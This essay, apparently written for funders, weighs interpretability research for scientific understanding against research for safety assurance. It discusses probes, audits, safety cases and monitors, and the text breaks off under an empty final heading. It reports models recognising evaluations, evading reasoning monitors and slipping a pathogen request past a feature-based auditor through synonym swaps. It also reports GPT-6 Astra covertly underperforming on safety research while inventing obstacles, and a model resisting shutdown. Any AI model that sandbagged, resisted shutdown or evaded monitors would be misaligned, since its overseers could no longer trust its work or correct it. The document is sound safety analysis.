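# Funding interpretability research for scientific understanding or for safety assurance

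## Two reasons to fund interpretability research

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains why an AI model behaves as it does, often by examining what happens inside it. Engineers don't write a modern model's behaviour by hand. They design a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, but this doesn't explain how those numbers produce its answers. Attempts to work out what neural networks compute date back to the 1960s, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field. Companies, foundations, governments and investors now pay for this work, and they give two main reasons: it adds to scientific knowledge, and it may show that a particular system is safe. The two reasons often appear together. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives both in *Tracing the thoughts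 of a large language model* (2025), where the aims are to understand better what models can do and to help make sure that they do what their developers intend. The two reasons still lead to different funding choices, because a result that fully satisfies one can fall well short of the other.

### What researchers look at inside a model

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are numbers learned in training, and they stay the same from one question to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, so they change with every word. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that uses weights and activations. Researchers call methods that use a model's internals white-box, and those that use only its inputs and outputs black-box.

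Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answers "Austin". From the outside nobody can tell whether the computation passed through Texas or whether training had simply tied the word Dallas to the word Austin. To find out, a researcher looks for a feature, which is a concept or property that a network represents in its activations. Here the interesting feature is Texas. It rarely sits in one neuron, because networks seem to represent far more concepts than they have neurons, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If *h* is the list of activations at some point in the network, they write

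*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction for one concept and each α is the strength of that concept for the input at hand. On the Dallas question the α for Texas should be large and the α for California close to zero. Barez and colleagues regard this picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since other researchers have found features that no single straight direction captures.

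Most of the standard tools follow from the equation. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from activations. To train one for Texas, researchers collect activations from many sentences that involve Texas and many that do not, then fit a formula that separates them. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change behaviour, for instance by subtracting some of the Texas direction and adding some of the California direction. Researchers must name the concept before using either tool, but with a sparse autoencoder they label the features afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split activations into many features, with only a few active at once.

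A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. When Anthropic's researchers traced the Dallas question through Claude, they found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which activated features that favour saying "Austin". They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so both guesses about the model were partly right. When they replaced the Texas features with California's, the model answered "Sacramento".

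That last experiment, the swap, is stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that the model uses the information, not just that the information is present in the activations. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for work that makes causal claims like this, so a probe doesn't qualify until someone intervenes on the direction it found. Many researchers use the word more loosely, and a funder will see both usages in proposals.

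### Two justifications, often for the same work

Funders may support a project because they expect it to produce either general knowledge of how models work, whatever its first use (the understanding goal), or evidence that a given system is safe enough for a given use (the assurance goal). The Dallas circuit serves the understanding goal well because it shows that a language model can chain two facts internally, but it would not help a hospital decide whether to let the same model handle prescriptions.

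The same methods can serve both scientific understanding and safety assurance. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect deceptive answers in models of several sizes. The probes did no better than chance at 1.5 billion weights, reached 70 to 80 per cent accuracy above 7 billion, and passed 90 per cent on models built for step-by-step reasoning. A company could fund this work to get a warning indicator, which the researchers compare to the "check engine" light in a car. But they also mapped where in the network the signal sits, and found it close to absent in the early layers, strongest in the middle and slightly weaker after that. They then counted the directions that encode it by removing each one they found and searching again in what remained, and found from 20 in a small model to nearly 100 in larger ones. An operator can use the indicator without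 knowing that number, but it is essential for understanding how networks represent deception.

Scientific understanding and safety assurance have different standards of success. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so a value that close to 1 is strong evidence that the activations carry a signal. But an operator has to choose a threshold and accept the false alarms it produces. With the threshold set to flag 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the runs that contained falsification. At 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent. The experiment succeeded as a finding about activations, but a monitor that relied on the probe alone at the stricter setting would miss about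 four in five of those runs. Anyone paying for assurance should ask for the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate before looking at the AUROC.

### Stokes's two questions

Funders argued about understanding and use long before they funded work on neural networks. In *Completing the Bush Model*, the political scientist Donald Stokes classified research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and, separately, whether considerations of use guide it. Policymakers had come to picture all research as a line from basic to applied, after Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime research, wrote in 1945 that scientists perform basic research without thought of practical ends. Louis Pasteur's work belongs at both ends of that line, because he wanted to understand disease at the most fundamental level and also to stop milk from spoiling.

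| | Use does not guide it | Use guides it |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek it** | No name | Pure applied research (Edison) |

Niels Bohr had no immediate use in mind as he worked towards a model of the atom. Thomas Edison wanted to sell electric light and did not pursue the scientific meaning of his discoveries. Stokes did not name the fourth box, for research with neither aim, but insisted that some research belongs there. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur’s Quadrant*, quotes his example of the systematic research on markings and species behind a field guide to birds. A catalogue of machine-labelled features, compiled before anyone has a question to answer with it, would probably belong there too.

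Interpretability projects fall in different parts of the grid. Neel Nanda and colleagues' 2023 study of a tiny network that does modular addition, the arithmetic used to add hours on a clock, belongs near Bohr. They recovered the algorithm the network had learned, which turns numbers into rotations around a circle. This arithmetic doesn't require a neural network, so the study was interesting for whether people could reverse-engineer a learned algorithm at all.

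McKenzie and colleagues' 2025 probe, which detects high-stakes conversations such as requests for investment advice, belongs in Edison's box, the category for purely applied research. They compared the performance of several ways of combining activations across a text. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), one version performs comparably to language models fine-tuned as monitors while using up to a million times less computation.

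*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of research in Pasteur's box. The work was meant to improve deception monitors, and it also found that there are different kinds of deception. A single universal probe improved detection by 0.032 AUROC, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. The choice of instructions used to train the probe explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, and the paper concludes that those instructions capture the intent to deceive more than the content of any particular lie. It therefore recommends that an organisation decide which kinds of deception it fears and deploy probes to match.

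OpenAI's work on sparse circuits is harder to place. Its researchers train new language models in which most of the connections are zero, so that the circuits are small enough for a person to follow. Leo Gao, a member of the team, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that half a dozen attention channels and neurons are now enough to explain behaviours as complex as those that took more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each in 2022. Gao admits that the comparison is a little unfair, because the older circuit came from an existing model and the newer ones come from models built to be readable. The method cannot itself scale to the largest models. The project looks like Bohr's in what it delivers today but like Pasteur's in its motive, since Gao hopes eventually to find out whether a model is scheming against its developers. Stokes did not say how remote a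 use may be before it stops counting as guidance, an omission that matters in a field where so much basic work cites a safety benefit years away.

*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a 2026 position paper, recommends that both basic and applied researchers move towards Pasteur's box, in the hope of finding solutions that generalise and have known limits. The hope is reasonable, but Stokes's work does not support a general preference for that box. Klahr points out that Stokes drew no arrows towards it and never advised governments to favour it. According to *Pasteur's Quadrant*, a LessWrong forum essay named after Stokes's book, the line between basic and applied research is sharpest when the research is still a proposal for funding. Applicants can describe almost any interpretability project as use-inspired, so rewarding that description will mostly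 lead more applicants to use it.

### Ambitious and pragmatic programmes

Researchers argue more about research programmes than about categories. Ambitious interpretability aims for a complete or near-complete account of how a network computes. Pragmatic interpretability aims to solve specific safety problems with any method that helps, and its practitioners judge it by results on tasks. Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had moved from the ambitious programme to the pragmatic one, made the case for the pragmatic one in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They measure progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for safety problems expected in later models. Barez and colleagues describe one such task, in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams to discover it. Nanda and colleagues also advise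 starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probing, and designing new ones only if those fail.

Some researchers defend ambitious interpretability work on safety grounds, so the divide between ambitious and pragmatic work does not match the divide between understanding and assurance. Gao argues for complete understanding largely because a developer who knows why a safeguard works has some idea of when it will stop working, and future systems will probably differ a good deal from present ones. *Fundamental vs applied mechanistic interpretability research* argues that current methods find representations that researchers look for, and that finding some dangerous circuits is little evidence of whether others exist. To be confident that a model contains none, someone would need a way to identify all of its circuits. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend the ambitious programme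 to anyone whose main aim is to guarantee the absence of harmful behaviour in the long term.

The argument shows that partial methods cannot prove absence, but it leaves open whether complete methods will ever exist. A commenter on Gao's post doubts they will, because a large model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind, and answering even a narrow question requires proof that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. The commenter adds that if the goal is only to get more robust answers than today's, it is hard to distinguish from pragmatic work. Gao grants that full understanding may be impossible and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available measures of it.

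Pragmatic work does not always aim at assurance either. Nanda and colleagues leave room for projects that begin in curiosity, if researchers limit the time and check the result on a proxy task. Their applied tools also don't give a verdict on safety. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that probes are boring but work, and that the field needs a portfolio of methods which each add some confidence. That confidence is worth funding, but a developer still has to argue from it that a given system is safe in a given use.

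### Who decides, and with what

AI laboratories control money, staff, computing power and access to models, and access is the hardest of these for outsiders to buy. Probes need a model's activations, which companies seldom expose in their commercial products. *AgentDecept* worked around this by replaying transcripts from Google's Gemini through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and training probes on that model's activations. This may be enough to flag a suspicious transcript, but it provides no evidence about Gemini's internals.

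Foundations mostly give grants, which pay for salaries and computing time, but they can also shape what the field regards as its problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), written on behalf of the foundation Schmidt Sciences, presents scientific and engineering goals together. Governments can also make grants, as well as staff their own institutes, provide public computing, and compel access by law. Investors provide money in exchange for ownership and eventually need a product. *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital with the head of the interpretability company Goodfire, lists safety assurance alongside debugging and customisation, while Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* presents the company as searching for an underlying science.

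Money does not easily buy the other resources this research needs. Barez and colleagues write that mechanistic analysis takes researcher time and computing power, and that iteration is slow. The pool of people is also small. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that pragmatic interpretability has 30 to 60 full-time staff, so a laboratory that reassigned ten of them would move between a sixth and a third of the total.

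Barez and colleagues consider how to divide resources among research programmes an open problem, and not a technical one. A funder can approach it in steps. The first is to state what evidence would count as assurance, because until then nobody can say how far present methods fall short. The second is to examine the choices that laboratories, foundations and governments have already made, and their reasons. The third is to estimate the benefits of understanding from the history of basic research and from interpretability's own record. Comparing portfolios comes fourth because it depends on two quantities that nobody knows in advance: the payoff delay, which is the time between funding a project and being able to use its result, and the deadline, which is the date by which a safety result must exist to affect the systems that need it. The rules for continuing or stopping a project come last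 in the reasoning, but the funder should write them down before giving out any money.

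## Stating what safety assurance would require

Safety assurance can mean anything from a mathematical proof to an alarm that usually works, and each kind requires different interpretability results. A funder who hasn't decided which kind to pay for cannot judge how far a project is from delivering it. Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to maintain its payment code but worries that the agent might deliberately leave a security hole. The developer could make any of five claims, listed here from strongest to weakest.

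| Claim | What it would mean for the bank | What interpretability must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about behaviour | The agent leaves no hole on any input in a defined set | An explanation exact enough for a computer to check |
| Bound on the failure rate | The agent leaves a hole in fewer than one task in a million | An estimate of failures too rare to turn up in tests |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that the agent is acceptably safe in this job | Evidence for particular steps, such as the absence of a hidden goal |
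| Audit | Auditors who find most planted faults found none here | A search that works when nobody knows the fault in advance |
| Monitor | An alarm catches a known share of attempts | A signal in the activations, with few false alarms |

The order is rough, because a safety case can rest on any of the other four and is then no stronger than they are.

### Proofs about behaviour

A proof needs a precise statement. "Picks the largest of four numbers" is precise, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "leaves no security hole" that covers everything a bank would mean by it. The proof also has to be short enough for a computer to finish. The crudest method is to try every possible input, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word inputs.

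In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network shortens the proof of its performance. They trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network used in language models, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Each had a single attention head, the component that sets how much each position in the input contributes to the output. The researchers analyzed one network and found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, so the largest dominates, and then copies whatever it weighted most. Measurements on all 151 networks agreed with this account.

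Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that the result of a certain calculation on the weights can never exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is a computer's run of that calculation on the actual network, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The length of the proof is measured by the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

The brute-force proof checks all 16.8 million possible inputs in about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92 per cent. A second proof uses the fact that an attention head averages its inputs. If the network is right on every related sequence with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequence with four, so the computer can skip most of the cases. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and guarantees at least 95.3 per cent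 accuracy. The shortest proofs, at about 2²¹ operations, also rely on the finding that small numbers get very little weight. They group all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case for the whole group. The best of these proofs guarantees 70.2 per cent. A proof of the same length guarantees only 34.9 per cent if it omits a step that relies on knowing which parts of the network barely vary.

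Understanding shortens a proof because the proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. A more accurate explanation leaves less out, so it tightens the guarantee without lengthening the proof. Gross and colleagues found that the more closely a network's attention followed the simple rule about larger numbers, the tighter the guarantee tended to be for a proof of fixed length. A funder can therefore grade an explanation by the proof it makes possible. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to score any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity, however researchers arrived at it.

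The obstacle to proving guarantees about larger models is that small errors accumulate. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in networks with one layer, while large language models have dozens. They tried to save more computation by simplifying each of several matrices before multiplying them. Each simplification introduced a small error, and since nobody knew how the errors combined, the researchers had to assume that they reinforced one another. The calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors cancel out in practice.

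Other researchers have since proved narrower statements about larger networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents circuits in vision models, with proofs that each circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full network's across a whole region of inputs. Circuits found by the usual method of sampling could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input. For language models, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves limits on the gap between a model's computation and the more readable networks, such as sparse autoencoders, that researchers use to interpret it. The proofs cover one layer at a time because the software cannot yet handle a whole model. Retraining one autoencoder for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, cut the proven limit by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of the 20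 most active features provably stayed in the top 20 when synonyms replaced words in the input.

These proofs show that an explanation is faithful within limits, but a bank cannot use them directly. The British research agency ARIA has pursued guarantees about the behaviour of a whole system in its Safeguarded AI programme, but no one can yet provide such guarantees for language models.

### Failures too rare to see in tests

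A developer who cannot prove that failures never happen may still be able to show that they are rare. If a system fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, it takes about 4.7 million.

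OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0 per cent. That is a large improvement, but anyone who relies on this score needs to know the number of runs, because zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a failure rate of 3 per cent, and zero in 1,000 runs with a rate of 0.3 per cent.

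The formula also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both, but the second assumption is doubtful. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, concluded that the model recognised evaluations so often that Apollo's tests had lost much of their value. More tests of the same kind would not help, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test can pass three million of them and still behave differently in real use.

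Interpretability could help here by estimating the failure rate from the weights instead of from behaviour. This is the main goal of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a mostly theoretical research organisation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a detector labels an output catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold at once, and each holds one time in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate this, but someone who knows the structure can measure each condition separately with about three million samples in all.

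The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Mechanistic interpretability would therefore have to provide separate evidence that the conditions are independent.

ARC conjectures that estimating a network's average output from its structure can always be at least as accurate as sampling. The average of *N* random samples has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by *N*. ARC believes that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that an algorithm could use to match that error in the same computing time. ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read the explanation, so a funder who backs this programme for assurance might get a trustworthy estimate and learn very little about how models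 work.

So far the method works on untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) deals with multilayer perceptrons (plain stacks of neurons without attention) that have random weights. The algorithm estimates a network's average output without running the network. It approximates the activations in each layer with a bell curve and tracks the main departures from that curve. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It did better still on rare events. Sampling *N* inputs reveals almost nothing about events much rarer than one in *N*, but with the same computation the algorithm sometimes estimated the probability of one-in-100*N* events to within 30 per cent.

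Training creates departures from the bell curve that the algorithm does not track, and ARC thinks the algorithm would need some form of advice about which ones matter. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) also leaves open whether the approach can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when the answer has to be very precise.

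ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, illustrates how hard trained networks are to explain. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, or learned numbers, trained on small tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC accepts an explanation only if it yields a good estimate of the network's accuracy from its parameters. For a network with 10 parameters, ARC's researchers worked out an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They believe they more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters.

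The researchers studied a network with 432 parameters that handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. They found groups of neurons that track the largest number so far, or the largest apart from the most recent one, and used the same idea to build a slightly bigger network by hand that reaches 99 per cent. But they could not turn these findings into an estimate that competes with running the original network on random lists, and they would regard doing so as a major breakthrough.

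ARC's standard is strict, and plenty of useful work would fail it, but it is the right standard for a funder who wants a failure rate. The 432-parameter network shows that progress in understanding a network may not provide that rate. The researchers could name features and use them to design a better network, yet they could not calculate how often the original goes wrong.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must write them. The writer starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

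For the bank's agent, the developer could make either of two arguments, neither of which depends on the model's actual goals. The first is that the agent isn't capable of hiding a security hole from the bank's reviewers, which the developer could support with tests of its abilities. If the agent is too capable for that argument, the developer could argue that the bank's safeguards would catch an attempt. The evidence for this would come from exercises in which one team makes the model behave as a saboteur and another tries to get useful work from it without suffering harm. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, a 2025 call for proposals in technical AI safety, calls these exercises control evaluations.

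A developer could also argue that the agent has no inclination to sabotage. Good behaviour is weak evidence for this if the agent can recognise a test, so evidence from inside the model would help most here. Such evidence could also strengthen behavioural tests. If researchers found a direction in the activations that represents being under evaluation, they could subtract it and see whether the agent still behaved well.

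No interpretability method can yet support that step alone. Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly. For now, interpretability can offer supporting evidence in a safety case that depends mostly on something else. A funder can ask applicants which claim in a safety case their result would support, and whether the case would still hold if the result were wrong. An applicant who cannot name a claim is probably proposing work aimed at scientific understanding, which may be worth funding for that purpose.

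### Audits and the value of a clean result

An audit is a search for faults in one model before its release. Researchers measure how good an audit is by planting faults and counting how many the auditors find. Open Philanthropy compares models with planted backdoors, which make them misbehave only on certain inputs, to a "challenge trial", a medical study that deliberately exposes volunteers to an infection. The hidden-goal exercise that Barez and colleagues describe works on the same principle.

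Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent has a hidden goal. The audit catches 80 per cent of such goals and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of models that have none. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden goal and the audit misses 20 of them. Of the 900 without one, 855 pass. The chance that a model which passes has a hidden goal is

20 / (20 + 855) ≈ 2.3 per cent

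An alarm, meanwhile, raises the chance to 64 per cent, which is enough to justify further investigation but not enough to settle the matter.

The 80 per cent figure came from planted faults, and researchers can only plant faults they have thought of. A goal that a model picked up by accident in training may leave different traces. If the audit catches only 40 per cent of real cases, 60 faulty models pass along with the 855 sound ones, and the chance that a model that passed is faulty is about 6.6 per cent. The audit would have removed only about a third of the original risk, and readers could not tell this from its report.

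The remaining risk also depends on the starting figure. A developer who starts at 50 per cent still has a 17 per cent risk after a clean result from the better audit. To get from 10 per cent down to one in a thousand, the audit would have to catch more than 99 per cent of real hidden goals. To support that figure, auditors would need to catch every hidden goal in hundreds of realistic test cases. An applicant who promises a better audit should therefore say how the planted faults differ from natural ones and test the method on faults that another team designed.

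Open Philanthropy's call also prioritises defences that detect a triggering input when it arrives. It gives lower priority to determining whether a model has a backdoor at all, or working out the trigger from the model's weights, because these tasks are harder.

### Monitors

A monitor checks each input or action while the system is in use, so it needs only a signal that is better than chance and takes little enough compute to run all the time. Interpretability has the most to offer here. But the probe in *AgentDecept*, at its looser setting, flagged 2 per cent of harmless steps. At that rate, a bank whose agent takes a million steps a day would get about 20,000 false alarms daily, and a second check that uses more compute would have to sort them.

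A monitor can also fail when someone rewords a request. Ladner and Althoff describe a safety auditor that reads a model's most active features and blocks a request about cultivating a pathogen. After a few words are replaced with synonyms, the most active features relate to workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through. To measure the problem, they listed the 20 most active features before and after a change and calculated the share of all listed features that appeared on both lists. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced this overlap to 27 per cent in the worst layer of GPT-2, as read through a sparse autoencoder. Other models did better, with 37 to 62 per cent. Some of this instability comes from the model rather than the tool, since GPT-2 changed its next word after 21 per cent of these small edits, but the alarm is equally unreliable for its users in either case.

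Developers currently depend heavily on black-box monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that models of this class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when instructed to try. OpenAI concludes that auditing techniques that go beyond the written reasoning have become more important. This is a good reason to fund monitors that read activations, but it is not evidence that they would do better against the same models.

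### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One example is enough to show that a fault exists, but showing that none exists requires ruling out every input that might trigger one and every mechanism that might produce one, including mechanisms nobody has imagined.

Research on editing a model's knowledge shows how a partial check can mislead. Neel Nanda described an example to Robert Wiblin, an interviewer at 80,000 Hours. Researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave train directions to Rome, so the new fact seemed to have replaced the old one. Later work suggested that the edit had added a new and much stronger record without deleting the old one. If a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". Nanda thinks that methods for making models forget dangerous information have the same defect,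 and Open Philanthropy likewise says in its call that existing methods fail to remove such information. A developer who published a model's weights because it no longer answered questions about bioweapons might still be publishing that knowledge.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that looking inside models might let researchers systematically block all jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules), where today they can only discover them one at a time. Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but argues against that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He accepts that a deceptive model could fake good behaviour, but says that people who reject behavioural tests for this reason hold interpretability to a lower standard. He argues that interpretability tools also make errors,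 that networks pack many concepts into the same neurons, and that nobody knows whether understanding 90 per cent of a model, or even 99.99 per cent, would be enough to rule out deception. By high reliability he means something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he expects neither interpretability nor behavioural testing to provide it for systems far more capable than people.

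He is less sure about the long term. A change in how developers build models, or large numbers of AI systems doing the research, might produce methods he cannot foresee. He is forecasting human research along present lines, so a funder who expects AI to do most of the research should give his argument less weight.

One reader of the essay suggested that researchers who understand 99.9 per cent of a model could make it safe by running only that part and leaving out the unexplained remainder, where a deceptive circuit might be. Others replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts of models they address, and that a reconstruction of the model can carry over behaviour nobody has explained. Ladner and Althoff's measurements support the second objection, since the gap between GPT-2 and its readable replacements grows in the later layers, arguably to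 the point where the features no longer mean much.

The first commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubts that full understanding is possible and raises a practical difficulty even for assurance that falls short of proof. When researchers disable one component of a model, others may compensate, which is called self-repair. Some components also push against the answer that the model eventually gives. A researcher who removes a suspicious component and sees no change therefore can't conclude that it was doing nothing. The commenter still wants ambitious projects in the portfolio because many of them seem more likely to carry over to very different future systems.

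Partial explanations can still be useful. Nanda's own case for interpretability is that its errors differ from those of other methods. In the audit example, the chance of a hidden goal after one clean result was 2.3 per cent. Suppose a second audit examines the model's internals, catches only 40 per cent of hidden goals and has the same 5 per cent rate of false alarms. If its errors are independent of the first audit's, a second clean result lowers the chance to about 1.5 per cent. An independent audit that catches 80 per cent would lower it to about 0.5 per cent. But if the second audit makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 2.3 per cent, however high its detection rate. Researchers can measure how much the audits' errors overlap by running both on the same planted faults and counting those that only the internal method finds. That count is more useful to a funder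 than the method's detection rate alone.

### A fault that behavioural comparison can find

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) described a real fault in GPT-6 Astra, the model that had scored zero on the test for exceeding its permitted target. Staff had seen it drop working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. To check, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. The model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the work was supposed to advance capabilities, but about 10 per cent when it was supposed to advance safety. It did not disclose that it was doing worse. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

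The comparison works only when staff have a suspicion they can test with two versions of the same task. If a model covertly underperformed equally on both versions, the comparison would show no gap.

The cause of a gap would also be unclear, because the model might object to some of the safety tasks or misread what the safety version requires.

Behavioural methods can also sometimes find causes. Nanda told Wiblin about a model that appeared to resist being shut down. His team read its reasoning and suspected it was confused about whether finishing its task took priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more, the resistance disappeared, and they ended the project without using any interpretability tools. The developer could likewise test its explanations for the gap by rewording the tasks to remove each suspected cause.

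The developer could decide from the performance gap alone not to trust the model with unsupervised safety research, but it would need more evidence to approve a retrained version. If retraining closed the gap on these tasks, the model might have stopped holding back, or it might have learned to hold back only where nobody compares its work. Testing it on more matched tasks would reduce this doubt for the kinds of work they cover. For other kinds of work, the developer would need evidence about the mechanism, such as a feature that is active when the model holds back and an experiment in which suppressing that feature restores the lost performance.

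## How AI laboratories have chosen

AI laboratories have to assign their interpretability researchers before anyone knows which methods will provide assurance. In November 2025 OpenAI published early results from an attempt to build networks that people can fully understand. Weeks later Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up on complete understanding. Anthropic's chief executive had already set a goal of detecting most problems in a model by 2027. In December 2026 the company's interpretability team said that it too had moved towards work expected to produce useful results sooner. The laboratories published their reasons, some of which have held up better than others.

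### Google DeepMind gives up complete reverse-engineering

Google DeepMind's team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, its own and other people's. Its best evidence is its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. At first the team judged an autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilt a model's activations from a few active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a smaller error would let researchers do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalls learning little from the first half of that year.

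The team learned more once it put the autoencoders to use. It had predicted that a probe built from their features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly wrong. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simple probes and steering vectors worked better than autoencoders. The autoencoders were most useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of.

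*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes further obstacles. Larger autoencoders find concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the error contains real parts of the computation. Modern models also choose words partly at random, reason at length and use outside tools, so researchers have far more to explain than a single answer. These obstacles are good evidence against expecting a complete account of a network from sparse autoencoders, but weaker evidence against methods that don't use them. The team accepts that more ambitious goals might be reachable with more time and investment.

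Models had also become better subjects for this research. Before 2025 they hardly ever behaved differently because they recognised a test, so researchers could not practise suppressing that behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved this way often enough for Anthropic's researchers to try suppressing it, and a simple steering vector partly worked.

One commenter doubted that success on today's models is good evidence about later ones, which may be scheming and watching for researchers' tricks. For example, a researcher can write the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue, but a more capable model might recognize the trick. The commenter preferred to give a model the troublesome trait artificially and study that model. A member of the team replied that such models are good for testing one narrow prediction but poor for open exploration, because researchers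 may end up studying quirks of the artificial training. The commenter largely agreed.

#### Which premises the team needs

The team gives two premises for its approach. Its main priority is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, goes well. It also wants its work to be useful within about ten years. The approach does not depend entirely on either premise. The team would still work in roughly the same way if it had other long-term goals, and it thinks frequent feedback speeds up research even if AGI is 20 years away.

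The team gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives within two to five years of December 2025, or between late 2027 and late 2030. It considers those cases the most important to influence and the easiest to study, because the dangerous systems would then resemble present ones. It concedes that people confident in much longer timelines won't share all of its urgency.

A funder who wants scientific understanding for its own sake doesn't accept the first premise, so much of the advice about choosing safety problems doesn't apply. The advice to check insights against objective tasks still does. The team's decision therefore doesn't imply that understanding isn't worth funding.

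The ten-year premise drew the strongest objection in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One researcher argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. A defender of the team replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

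The critic wanted research that, if it succeeded, would let people know beforehand that an AI system is safe. The defender thought that monitoring and similar methods could prevent a catastrophe, though not necessarily in a way that anyone could confirm in advance. Both positions are reasonable, but only the critic's is about assurance in the strict sense. A funder can accept the case for pragmatic work as a way to reduce risk and still have no one working on the evidence a strong safety case would need.

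#### The marginal researcher

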